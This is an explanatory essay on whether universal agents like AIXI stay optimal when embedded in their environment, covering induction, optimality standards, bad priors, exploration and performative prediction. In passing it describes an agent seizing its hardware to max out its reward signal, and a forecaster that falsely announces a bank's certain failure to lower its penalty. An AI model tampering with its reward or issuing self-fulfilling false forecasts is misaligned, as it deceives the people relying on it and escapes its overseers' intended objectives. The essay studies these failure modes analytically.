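# Is a universal agent optimal in an environment that contains it? Embeddedness, self-caused change and computational lag

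## What is a universal agent, and what does it assume about its environment?

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a learner and decision-maker that starts with no knowledge of its environment and aims to do well in any environment that a computer program could generate. It predicts with a weighted mixture of all such programs and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that mixture. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Nobody can run AIXI because it would need unlimited computation, but it gives a precise definition of ideal learning and planning that people can prove theorems about.

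Those theorems assume that agent and environment are two separate machines that exchange messages. Real agents are part of the world they act on. The world stores a robot's program, supplies its electricity and can crush it. Proofs settle part of the question of how much of AIXI's claimed optimality still holds in that setting, and the rest is disputed. The answer depends on how AIXI predicts, which is the subject of a separate theory older than AIXI.

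### Programs as hypotheses

Ray Solomonoff published that theory in 1964. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) connects it with two conflicting maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Occam advised dropping all but the simplest. Solomonoff's method keeps every theory but gives simpler ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter also argue that any induction problem, such as whether the next raven will be black or what the stock market will do tomorrow, can be recast as predicting what comes next in a sequence, so it is enough to consider a stream of bits.

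A hypothesis is then a program that outputs bits, or probabilities for bits. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. The weighted sum of all the hypotheses is the universal mixture. When a new bit arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave that bit, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a program predicted 0 with certainty and the bit is 1, its weight falls to zero and stays there.

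For example, suppose the sequence begins 1, 0, 1 and there are three hypotheses: "always 1" with weight 1/2, "alternates 1, 0" with weight 1/4 and "fair coin" with weight 1/4.

| Bit seen | Mixture's probability for it | Loss | "Always 1" | "Alternates" | "Fair coin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.134 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 0 | 0.357 | 1.030 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
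| 1 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.111 |

The second bit, a 0, rules out the hypothesis with the most weight. The mixture had assigned a 0 low probability, so its prediction loss is largest at this step. After the third bit, "alternates" has weight 0.889 and the coin has 0.111. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore 0.889 plus half of 0.111, which is 0.944.

### Why the mixture cannot lose by much

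The loss in the table is log loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came. A correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing, and a forecast of 1/2 costs ln 2, about 0.69. Losses add where probabilities multiply, so the total loss on a sequence x is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to x as a whole. Write ξ for the mixture, μ for the true distribution and w for the weight of μ in the mixture. Then:

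```
ξ(x)  =  w·μ(x) + (terms that are never negative)  ≥  w·μ(x)

[−ln ξ(x)] − [−ln μ(x)]  ≤  ln(1/w)
```

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives this proof for every finite sequence, so the bound also holds for the expected loss, however long the sequence. In the example, the true rule is "alternates", which has weight 1/4 and incurs no loss. The mixture's total loss can therefore never exceed ln 4 ≈ 1.39. After three bits it is 1.27. If the alternation continues forever, the total rises towards ln 4 without reaching it.

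For a program of ℓ bits, the bound is ℓ·ln 2. In a world with a 1,000-bit program, the predictor's surplus loss over all of time is at most 693 units, so it cannot keep making large errors at a steady rate. The same inequality implies that, with probability 1 under the true distribution, the mixture's forecasts approach the true probabilities.

It is less clear how much of this the theory owes to Occam's razor. Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for simplicity explains the bound, because any other set of positive weights would give one of the same form. He has a related doubt about the choice of programming language, or universal Turing machine, which is a machine that can run the programs of every other. For any two such machines, translating one's programs for the other adds at most a fixed length, but that length depends on the pair. For a given sequence, one can therefore choose two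 machines that make the ratio between its probabilities arbitrarily large or small.

The proof requires the weight w on the true environment to be positive, a condition called realizability, or a grain of truth. If w is 0, then ln(1/w) is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

### Approximation without a known error

No program can compute the universal mixture exactly. Some of the programs in it run for ever without printing another bit, and no procedure can identify all of them. Their weight goes to neither continuation, so the mixture's probabilities for "next comes 0" and "next comes 1" can add up to less than 1. (The technical name for such a leaky distribution is a semimeasure.)

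Some incomputable quantities can still be approximated, and two kinds of approximation matter for universal agents. A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program can produce a never-decreasing series of estimates that converges to it. The mixture's probability for a given string is lower semicomputable because a program can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ) to a running total whenever one of length ℓ finishes printing the string. A quantity is limit-computable if some program's estimates converge to it but may rise and fall on the way, with no known error at any moment. The mixture's forecasts are only limit-computable, because the probability of the next bit is a ratio of two running totals, which rises when the numerator grows and falls when the denominator grows.

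Sterkenburg points out that to issue a forecast, one has to stop approximating at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which is no longer universal.

No computable predictor is universal, by an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor p, there is a program that runs p on the bits so far and then prints a bit to which p gave a probability of at most 1/2. The program's output is a computable sequence, so a universal predictor's total loss on it stays under a fixed bound. But p loses at least ln 2 on every bit, so its total loss grows without bound and p is not universal.

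The sequence in this proof comes from a program that contains the predictor and reacts to its forecasts. This setup is contrived for weather forecasting, but much less so for a predictor that runs in the world it predicts, alongside other things that could simulate it.

### From predictor to agent

AIXI adds actions. In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that maps histories to actions. An environment maps a history and an action to a probability distribution over the next percept. Leike (2016) warns in a footnote to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. It gives probabilities for the percept that follows an action, but not for the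 action itself.

The hypotheses are now programs that read actions and print percepts, while the weights and the updating stay as before. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the agent into one line, which in slightly condensed notation reads:

```
a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))
```

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. U is the universal machine, q is a program of length ℓ(q), e_k is the percept in cycle k with r_k as its reward, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. The rightmost sum adds up the weights of all programs that print exactly the percepts e_1…e_m when given the actions a_1…a_m. Since the past percepts are already fixed, only programs that agree with the history contribute, and the agent learns only through this filtering. The formula omits the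 rescaling of weights, which would divide every action's score by the same number and so wouldn't change which action scores highest. The square bracket contains the total reward from the current cycle through cycle m. To its left, the formula averages over the percepts, which the environment determines, and maximises over the agent's actions.

The maxima and the sums have to alternate in the order of events. Suppose that a prize worth 1 is in either the left box or the right box, with equal weight on each, and that the agent has two cycles and may open only one box. It can open a box at once or spend the first cycle peeking. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would win 1/2 on average, whichever box it opened. In AIXI's formula, the second maximum is inside the sum over the first percept, so the second action can depend on what the agent saw. Peeking is therefore worth 1, compared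 with 1/2 for opening a box blind. AIXI explores only for this reason, so it explores only as far as the expected gain from the information, under its current weights, exceeds the reward it gives up by exploring.

More generally, a universal agent is any agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture over all computable, or all lower semicomputable, environments. AIXI uses the second, larger class. AIXI is at least as hard to compute as the mixture it uses. Hutter described it as limit-computable, but Leike later showed that the exact agent, which has to detect ties between equally good actions, is not limit-computable by default.

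### What "optimal" could mean

The value of a policy in an environment, from a given history onwards, is the expected sum of its future rewards, with later rewards discounted to keep the sum finite. If the agent knew the true environment μ, the optimal policy would be the one with the highest value in μ. But the agent does not know μ, and no policy can be best in every environment. Leike considers eight candidate standards of optimality, and the argument about AIXI depends mostly on three of them.

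A policy is Bayes-optimal if, from every history, it attains the highest value possible under the agent's own mixture ξ. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition. Bayes-optimality is relative to the agent's own beliefs, so how reassuring it is depends on what one thinks of those beliefs.

A policy is Pareto-optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one.

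Asymptotic optimality is more demanding. It requires that in every environment μ of the class the agent's value approaches the best value available:

```
V*_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t) → 0   as t → ∞
```

In this expression π is the agent's policy, V* is the highest value that any policy could get, and h_t is the history up to time t. Both values start from the history that π has produced, so early mistakes don't count against the agent, even irreversible ones. If a robot has driven off a cliff, for example, the standard compares it with the best that a robot at the bottom of the cliff could do.

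Hutter argued in 2012 that AIXI is a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but later results on these standards cast serious doubt on that claim. Some of the doubt is unrelated to where the agent is located, and the rest comes from what the formula assumes about the environment.

### Four assumptions

The assumptions are these.

1. The true environment is in the class, with positive weight in the mixture.
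2. The agent's actions come from outside the environment, as inputs to it.
3. The environment cannot alter the agent. It can only send percepts.
4. The environment waits while the agent thinks.

Leike states the first assumption explicitly. He covers the next two with what he calls the dualistic model, in which agent and environment are distinct and interact only through actions and percepts. He considers this model accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often false elsewhere. The assumption about waiting is implicit in the protocol, in which the agent acts and the environment then responds, and in the formula, which has no symbol for the time either side takes.

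*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains what is wrong with this picture through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. The paper calls agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. It gives embedded agents four features: they lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them. Such objections to AIXI were common but mostly informal, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tries to turn them into theorems.

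Membership in the class is the best defended of the four assumptions. Leike calls it a weak assumption, because current physical theory is computable as far as anyone knows, and because a finite region with finite energy can hold only finite information and change state only finitely often per second. This is a good argument for a world that doesn't contain AIXI, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* considers a world that contains a second AIXI, which is incomputable.

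This 2025 paper argues that because AIXI is not lower semicomputable, an environment that runs AIXI is not lower semicomputable either. The true environment therefore falls outside the class, and guarantees that assume it is in the class do not apply. A physical agent breaks the assumption for a different reason. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it, let alone all of them. The two failures should be treated separately because fixing one may not fix the other.

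Actions raise a different problem. In AIXI's formula the action a_k is a free variable, so the agent tries each value and looks at what the programs print. Emmy's action is a fact about the world, and a good enough model of the world already implies it. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, the probability that it takes the ten is zero, and the expected payoff conditional on taking the ten is 0/0.

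An agent that reasons by proof can do even worse. Suppose it takes the five if it finds a proof of the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". If such a proof existed, the agent would take the five, which would make the first half of the sentence true. The second half would also be true, because an implication with a false premise counts as true. The agent's logic can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it follows that the sentence is provable. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars, and further reasoning does not correct the mistake.

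The assumption that the environment cannot alter the agent shows up in AIXI's planning. In the formula, the agent keeps maximising by the same rule in every cycle up to m. A program q only prints percepts, so it cannot express that something else picks the actions from cycle 50 on. Alexei can treat himself as an unchanging atom, whereas Emmy consists of parts that she and the world can rearrange. Leike mentions a learning program that gains access to its own hardware and permanently sets its reward signal to the maximum. Hutter imagined AIXI as the brain of Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO, with battery level as part of the reward, and remarked that without a teacher early on it would simply run out of battery. In the formula, a flat battery can lower the rewards but cannot stop the agent from acting in later cycles.

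The model also assumes that the environment waits while the agent computes. A chess program playing without a clock loses nothing by thinking for another hour, but a robot in traffic can't wait that long. Leike answers the objection that real time is continuous by noting that a robot's electronics run at discrete frequencies anyway. This shows that the interaction can come in steps, but leaves open whether the world changes between them. Hutter also discusses AIXItl, a version of the agent with limits on time and program length, but these limits don't make the environment change while the agent computes. Demski and Garrabrant's four features don't include speed either, although it follows from their picture: if the agent runs on the world's own matter, the world advances by at least one step during each step of the agent's computation.

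## What do the agent's own actions do to its guarantees?

Even if all four assumptions hold, an agent's guarantees are weaker than a predictor's, because the agent's actions determine which part of the environment it sees. A weather forecaster's predictions don't affect the weather they see.

### Learning along one path

The loss bound carries over to agents almost unchanged. Whatever actions the agent takes, its total surplus loss is still at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true environment μ. But the bound covers only the percepts the agent receives. For example, an agent that turns left at every junction ends up with good forecasts of what follows a left turn, but the bound doesn't cover its forecasts of what would follow a right turn.

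Leike proves a matching result for values. If an agent follows a policy π for ever, then with probability 1 the value it expects from π approaches the value that π really has:

```
V^π_ξ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t) → 0   as t → ∞
```

The proof has two steps. First, because μ has positive weight, the mixture's probabilities for all future events under π approach the true ones. Second, the rescaled value is an average of rewards between 0 and 1, so if every event's probability is within δ of the truth, the value is too.

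This guarantee covers on-policy learning, about the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces, but not off-policy learning, about the histories that other behaviour would produce. Another policy may be worth much more than π in the true environment while the agent believes it is worth less. The agent then has no reason to follow that policy, so it never discovers that the policy is better.

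For example, suppose an agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, so a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. It has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, worth 5 in total, and another action it has never tried. The untried action gives a reward of 1 per step forever under one hypothesis, but drops the agent into a trap where every reward is 0 under the other. If the trap hypothesis has probability q, trying the action is worth 10(1 − q), which is less than 5 when q is above 1/2.

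If q is 0.6, trying is worth 4, so the agent takes the safe action and receives 0.5. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged, and the agent makes the same choice at every later step. Its forecasts of its own percepts are perfect from the start, but if there is no trap, it gives up half of the available reward for ever.

A more patient agent is no more willing to take the risk, because with a discount factor of 0.99 all the values are ten times larger and the threshold is still 1/2. The agent holds back because the mistake would be permanent. If the bad outcome were a single step at reward 0, after which the agent could go back to the safe action, trying would be worth 10(1 − q) + 4.5q, which is more than 5 as long as q is below about 0.91. Patience would then make the agent more willing to try, since a discount factor of 0.99 would raise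 the threshold to about 0.99.

In this example, refusing is the Bayes-optimal choice given the agent's beliefs, and if the trap is real, refusing also saves the agent. The choice depends on q, which stays at its prior value because the agent never gets any evidence about it.

### The choice of reference machine

A universal agent gets its prior from a reference machine, the universal Turing machine whose program lengths set the weights. For prediction, switching to a different machine changes the total loss by at most a fixed amount. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee by constructing reference machines that make it perform very badly.

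One of these machines gives AIXI what Leike and Hutter call the indifference prior. For an agent that lives for m steps and has two actions, 0 and 1, the machine reads the first m bits of every program as a scrambling key. It flips the agent's k-th action if the k-th bit of the key is 1, then runs the rest of the program on the scrambled actions. All keys have equal weight, so every possible sequence of scrambled actions has equal weight too, whatever the agent does. The mixture's forecast is therefore the same for every choice of actions, all policies have the same value, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This machine is contrived, as Leike and Hutter admit, because it has no program of m bits or fewer and would have to be rebuilt for an agent with a longer life.

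The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss. Pick any computable policy π, for instance "do nothing". Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π, and that pays 0 for ever after the first departure from π. Now give the agent the mixture

```
ξ′  =  ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ
```

with a small ε. This is still a universal mixture, since every environment in the class keeps some positive weight. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so no observation can shift the balance between them, and ν keeps a posterior weight of 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01 that is 99%. On a scale where 1 is the maximum reward at every step, a departure from π is then worth less than 0.01. The agent sticks to π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it.

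This amounts to the trap example with q = 0.99 and a trap behind every action that π wouldn't take. While the agent follows π, the rigged mixture predicts exactly as well as the ordinary one, so no test of predictive accuracy could reveal the problem. The rigged machine is also fairly close to an ordinary one, since an ordinary program needs only about −log₂ ε extra bits to run on it, or about 7 bits for ε = 0.01.

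Leike and Hutter work out what this does in simple problems. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π predicts only every third bit correctly. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π averages 1/3 per bit, while an agent that flips a coin averages 1/2. When choosing among slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays out something on average. However, an agent that cares only about the next reward still succeeds at predicting sequences, because the threatened punishment comes mostly after that reward. A Bayes-optimal agent whose horizon grows without bound also becomes optimal in the limit in ergodic Markov decision processes, where the next percept depends only on the current state and action and the agent can never cut itself off from any state.

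The approximation AIXItl has an additional weakness, because it runs only programs that it has proved, in some fixed formal system, never to overstate the value of their own policy. Leike describes a universal machine that behaves exactly like an ordinary one, except that it first spends some steps looking for a contradiction in arithmetic and would print an impossibly high value if it found one. On this machine, a proof within arithmetic that a program never overstates its value would also prove that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, no such proof exists unless arithmetic is inconsistent, so AIXItl has no programs to run, however much time it has.

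Ruling out such machines requires saying which machines are acceptable, and that is hard to do without simply picking a favourite. One could demand a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then the choice of standard machine matters in the same way. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine.

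Their theorems show that universality alone doesn't rule out a terrible prior, though they don't show that an ordinary machine would produce one. But the example with q = 0.6 needed only a moderately pessimistic prior and a mistake that the agent can't undo, so the problem isn't limited to machines designed by an adversary.

### Every policy is Pareto-optimal

Pareto optimality is defined without reference to a prior, but it is too weak to be a useful guarantee. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto-optimal for any universal prior. In the class of all computable environments, however, every policy is Pareto-optimal, including "do nothing".

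To see why, suppose some rival policy did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose differently after some history. Consider an environment that replays the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one π takes and 0 forever otherwise. π beats the rival in this environment, which contradicts the supposition. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. It also needs only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality would be just as trivial for a much smaller class of environments.

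That leaves asymptotic optimality, which is independent of the prior and which most policies fail.

### Exploring for ever

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would at least become optimal on average in the long run. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that in some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring. But the standard may be too high for any agent. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter studied what agents can achieve in the class of all deterministic computable environments, and split the standard into two. Strong asymptotic optimality is the version defined earlier. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap between V* and the agent's own value, averaged over its life so far, goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

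No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount function is computable, as all the usual ones are. Here is the proof for a discount factor of 0.9. In world A, the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0, so the best policy always goes up and has value 5. Whenever an agent is about to go down three times in a row, its value is at most 0.729 × 5, or about 3.6. A strongly optimal policy can therefore do this only finitely often. Let T be a time after the last such run. World B is identical to world A until T, but from then on three downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every down, beginning with the third. Always going down from T has value 8.1. But the policy never again goes down three times in a row, so it receives the same percepts in B as in A and its value stays at most 5.

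To converge in world A, an agent has to stop running long tests of actions that look bad, and after that it can't notice if those actions have become good. World B is an ordinary computable environment and could have a fair amount of weight in the agent's mixture.

Weak asymptotic optimality is achievable, but Lattimore and Hutter find that no computable deterministic policy achieves it. They use a variant of Putnam's argument, in which an environment runs a copy of the policy and gives a reward of 1 only for actions that differ from the policy's choice. This does not worry them much, because such an environment is about as complex as the policy and adversarial to it, and they think the world is not generally adversarial. However, they concede that an environment that is itself a learning agent could set off an arms race in complexity.

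The other restriction concerns how far ahead the agent looks. If the weight on the k-th reward is 1/(k(k + 1)), this distance grows in proportion to the agent's age, so a hidden reward may take as long to find as the agent has already lived. Even incomputable policies fail for this discount function, because an agent that keeps running such long searches would spend too much of its life on them, and one that stops would miss the reward.

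With a constant discount factor the horizon stays fixed, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that works. The agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of exploration that lasts log n steps, choosing its actions by coin flips. In the first million steps there are about 14 bursts, each at most about 20 steps long, which take up roughly 0.03% of the agent's time. But the bursts never stop, and they eventually become longer than any fixed length. If the agent keeps losing reward because its model is wrong, some short sequence of actions would expose the error. Each long enough burst has the same positive chance of including the right sequence, so over infinitely many bursts, one of them will include it with probability 1.

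Other designs add exploration to a Bayesian agent. BayesExp, by Tor Lattimore, estimates how much it could learn about the environment within its horizon. If that exceeds a threshold, which falls towards zero over time, it spends the whole horizon exploring. Otherwise it takes AIXI's action for one step. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in both deterministic and random environments, whatever the reference machine. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a limit-computable version.

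Thompson sampling is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, plays the best policy for that environment over one horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that the value of this policy converges to the optimal value. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the value converges on average over the random draws. At any given late step the agent is very unlikely to be exploring, but it never stops exploring.

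So AIXI's failure is a fault of AIXI, at least by the weak standard, and a known change to the agent corrects it.

### When mistakes are permanent

The drawback of the correction is that an agent that explores will eventually fall into the trap in the example, if the trap is real. With q at 0.6, a Thompson sampler draws the favourable hypothesis with probability 0.4 and takes the untried action whenever it does. The chance that it is still outside a real trap after ten draws is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The policy with random bursts also falls in eventually.

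Both agents still count as asymptotically optimal, as does the robot at the bottom of the cliff. Lattimore and Hutter point this out and suspect that it is unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps. The paper on bad priors criticizes the weak standard more strongly, because an agent can meet it by steering into a trap where the best policy is simple and the rewards are very low. BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

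Regret avoids this because it includes the damage from the beginning. It is the total reward that the best policy would have collected since the first step, minus what the agent has collected. An agent that learns well should have sublinear regret, meaning that its average loss per step goes to zero. But no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in general. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, the other leads to 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. In at least one of the two possible worlds, any policy has a chance of at least 1/2 of picking the wrong door. If it does, its regret grows by 1 at every step from then on.

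Leike shows that asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret if the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes and the discount function meets some minor conditions. Exploration is clearly the right policy in such environments. If some mistakes are permanent, exploring may destroy the agent, but caution may make it miss a large reward forever. Which is the bigger worry depends on how common such mistakes are, and the agent can't safely learn that by trial and error. It has to rely on its prior, so its choice of which risks to take still depends on the reference machine, a dependence that exploration was supposed to remove.

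### Forecasts that change their target

So far only actions other than prediction have changed what the agent sees, but a published forecast can also change the event it predicts. Suppose a traffic service announces each morning the probability f that a road will jam. Drivers who hear a high number take another route, so the true chance of a jam is 0.8 − 0.6f. This chance is 0.8 if the service announces 0 and 0.2 if it announces 1. The forecast is accurate only if f = 0.8 − 0.6f, which gives f = 0.5.

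The hypotheses of a Solomonoff predictor are programs that print bits and take no input, so none of them can express "the chance depends on what the service announces" unless it contains a simulation of the service. Suppose the service ignores its influence and always announces the jam rate it measured last season. It starts by announcing 0.2 and measures a rate of 0.68. When it announces 0.68 the next season, the rate falls to 0.392. Each measured rate is correct for the season before, but announcing it changes the rate.

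| Season | Announced chance | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.392 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 0.565 | 0.461 |
| 5 | 0.461 | 0.523 |

The errors shrink because each season multiplies the announcement's distance from 0.5 by −0.6. The announcements therefore approach the accurate value, even though the service does not know why. This happens only because drivers respond mildly to the forecast. Suppose instead that the chance of a jam is 0.95 for forecasts up to 0.45, falls in a straight line to 0.05 at a forecast of 0.55, and stays there for higher forecasts. The accurate forecast is still 0.5, but a service that starts at 0.6 will then alternate between 0.05 and 0.95 forever. A service that announced the average jam frequency over all past days would still settle at 0.5, because jams become rare when that average is above 0.5 and common when it is below.

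A predictor that ignores its influence may not arrive at the accurate number. Even if it does, it wrongly treats the chance of a jam as 0.5 whatever it announces. If it had announced 0.2 on the mild road, the chance would have been 0.68. Its forecasts are accurate only on-policy, much like those of the agent that never tries the second action.

The remedy is to treat the forecast as an action. The environment is then a program that reads f and produces a jam with probability 0.8 − 0.6f. This program is short and computable, so it has positive weight in the universal mixture, and nothing in it needs to simulate the forecaster. Suppose that the agent pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, counting a jam as 1 and no jam as 0. Its expected penalty is then

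```
(0.8 − 0.6f)·(1 − f)² + (0.2 + 0.6f)·f²  =  0.8 − 2.2f + 2.2f²
```

which is lowest at f = 0.5. An agent that has learned the response can announce 0.5 at once, and it can do the same on the road with the steep response, where copying last season's rate never settles.

To learn the response, however, the agent has to explore. An agent that has only announced numbers near 0.5 has little evidence about the rest of the curve, and one with a bad enough prior may never try other numbers. Caring only about the next reward, which was enough for ordinary sequences, can make things worse here, because such an agent will never accept a worse score today to find out how drivers react.

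An accurate forecast doesn't always get the best score, although it does in the road example. Suppose an agent forecasts the probability f that a bank will fail, and depositors react to the forecast so that the actual probability is 0.2 + 0.7f. The accurate forecast is f = 2/3, with an expected penalty of 0.22. If the agent announces 1 instead, the bank fails with probability 0.9 and the expected penalty is only 0.1. An agent that minimises its expected penalty will therefore falsely announce that failure is certain, which makes the bank more likely to fail and the outcome easier to predict. Treating the forecast as an action lets the agent model its influence correctly, but doesn't stop it from using that influence to make the world more predictable.

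In machine learning this subject is called performative prediction. A forecast is stable if it is accurate given the response it provokes, and optimal if it has the lowest loss once the response is taken into account. For the bank, the stable forecast is 2/3 and the optimal one is 1. Two of the facts used above also hold in other cases where the forecaster announces a single probability. If the response is continuous, at least one stable forecast exists, because the true chance can't be below the forecast at f = 0 or above it at f = 1, so the two must be equal for some f. And repeated correction converges if the response is a fixed function of the latest forecast and never changes by more than some fixed fraction, less than 1, of the change in the forecast. Neither fact holds for all computable environments, because the response can jump, as in a world that inverts every forecast, or depend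 on the whole history of announcements.

### What holds for a separate environment

With the environment still a separate program that has positive weight in the mixture and waits for the agent, these claims stand:

1. Whatever policy the agent follows, its forecasts of the percepts on its own path approach the true probabilities, and its total surplus loss is at most ln(1/w).
2. The value that the agent expects from the policy it follows approaches that policy's true value. It need not approach the value of the best policy.
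3. AIXI is Bayes-optimal under its own mixture. How well it does in the true environment can depend drastically on the reference machine.
4. Under discounting such as the geometric kind, an agent with added exploration can be asymptotically optimal for any reference machine, either as an average over its lifetime or as an average over its random choices. AIXI is not, and an agent that has walked into a trap still qualifies.
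5. If the environment always allows recovery, and the discount function meets Leike's conditions, such an agent also has sublinear regret.
6. If the agent's forecasts influence the environment and enter it as actions, the influence is one more thing to learn about the environment, with the same guarantees and the same gaps.

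## Can the agent's hypotheses include a world that contains the agent?

Every convergence result so far required the true environment to have positive weight in the agent's mixture. An environment that contains a second AIXI has zero weight, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its own hypotheses.

### How hard AIXI is to compute

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, place the agent in the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems into levels, the lowest being those an ordinary program can solve. The second level contains the problems a program could solve with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells whether any given program ever stops. The third level needs an oracle for programs that themselves use a halting oracle, and so on. The limit-computable quantities make up the second level, and an ordinary program cannot approximate anything above it.

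AIXI in its usual form, with discounted rewards and no last cycle, is above the second level for two reasons. It has to detect ties between actions, and no finite amount of approximation can distinguish a tie from a very small difference. Its value formula also counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing percepts, which are hard to recognise too. Leike and Hutter remove the need to detect ties by accepting any action whose value is within ε of the best, and they define value so that the environment doesn't have to run for ever. The resulting ε-optimal agent is limit-computable but not computable. For at least one reference machine, working out its actions is as hard as the halting problem.

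That is enough to exclude AIXI from its own hypothesis class. Suppose an environment shows the agent the moves of a second AIXI. The second AIXI doesn't randomise, so the environment gives each possible move a probability of 0 or 1. If these probabilities were lower semicomputable, a program could approximate them from below until the estimate for one move exceeded 1/2. That move would have to be the actual one, so the program would be computing AIXI's actions, which no program can do. The same argument excludes an environment that contains the ε-optimal version.

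### Two agents play matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose two AIXI agents play this game forever. For simplicity, assume both agents know the rules and care only about the current round. Each agent then predicts which side the other will show next and plays the side that would win.

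Suppose that each agent gives the other's true policy positive weight. Neither agent randomises, so each true policy gives probability 1 to the side the agent shows next. Each agent's forecast must then approach certainty about the side the other will show. From some round on, both agents would play the winning reply and win, which is impossible because every round has exactly one winner. Therefore, at least one agent has no grain of truth.

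This argument doesn't rely on computability, so a larger class of hypotheses won't help as long as the agents are deterministic. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Demski and Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that assuming realizability may be inconsistent in a game between learners, whereas in ordinary machine learning the assumption is usually consistent, even if unrealistic.

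Small classes can avoid the problem. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Their class contains, for each t, the policy "cooperate until step t or until the other player defects, then defect for ever". An agent that believes its opponent follows one of these policies does best by cooperating until a defection seems close enough, then defecting for ever. This policy is also in the class, so two such agents can have correct hypotheses about each other. But adding "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, means the class no longer contains the best response. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that contains the best responses to its own members.

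### Bounded loss on any sequence

One reply is that a predictor doesn't need a true hypothesis. The bound on the mixture's loss came from the inequality ξ(x) ≥ w·μ(x), and nothing in that inequality requires μ to be the source of x. Replace μ with any computable predictor ν, and let x come from anywhere:

```
[−ln ξ(x)] − [−ln ν(x)]  ≤  ln(1/w_ν)      for every sequence x
```

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant, even if the world is incomputable or hostile. MIRI recommends thinking of the hypotheses as experts and their weights as the trust placed in them. On this reading, AIXI assumes only that every method of predicting the world is computable, not that the world itself is.

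This answers a good part of the objection. If a scientist's forecasting method is computable, the scientist can't outdo the mixture by more than a constant in any world. But the comparison covers only computable predictors. A world that contains AIXI may be quite predictable for a device with AIXI's powers, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the mixture will predict as well as such a device.

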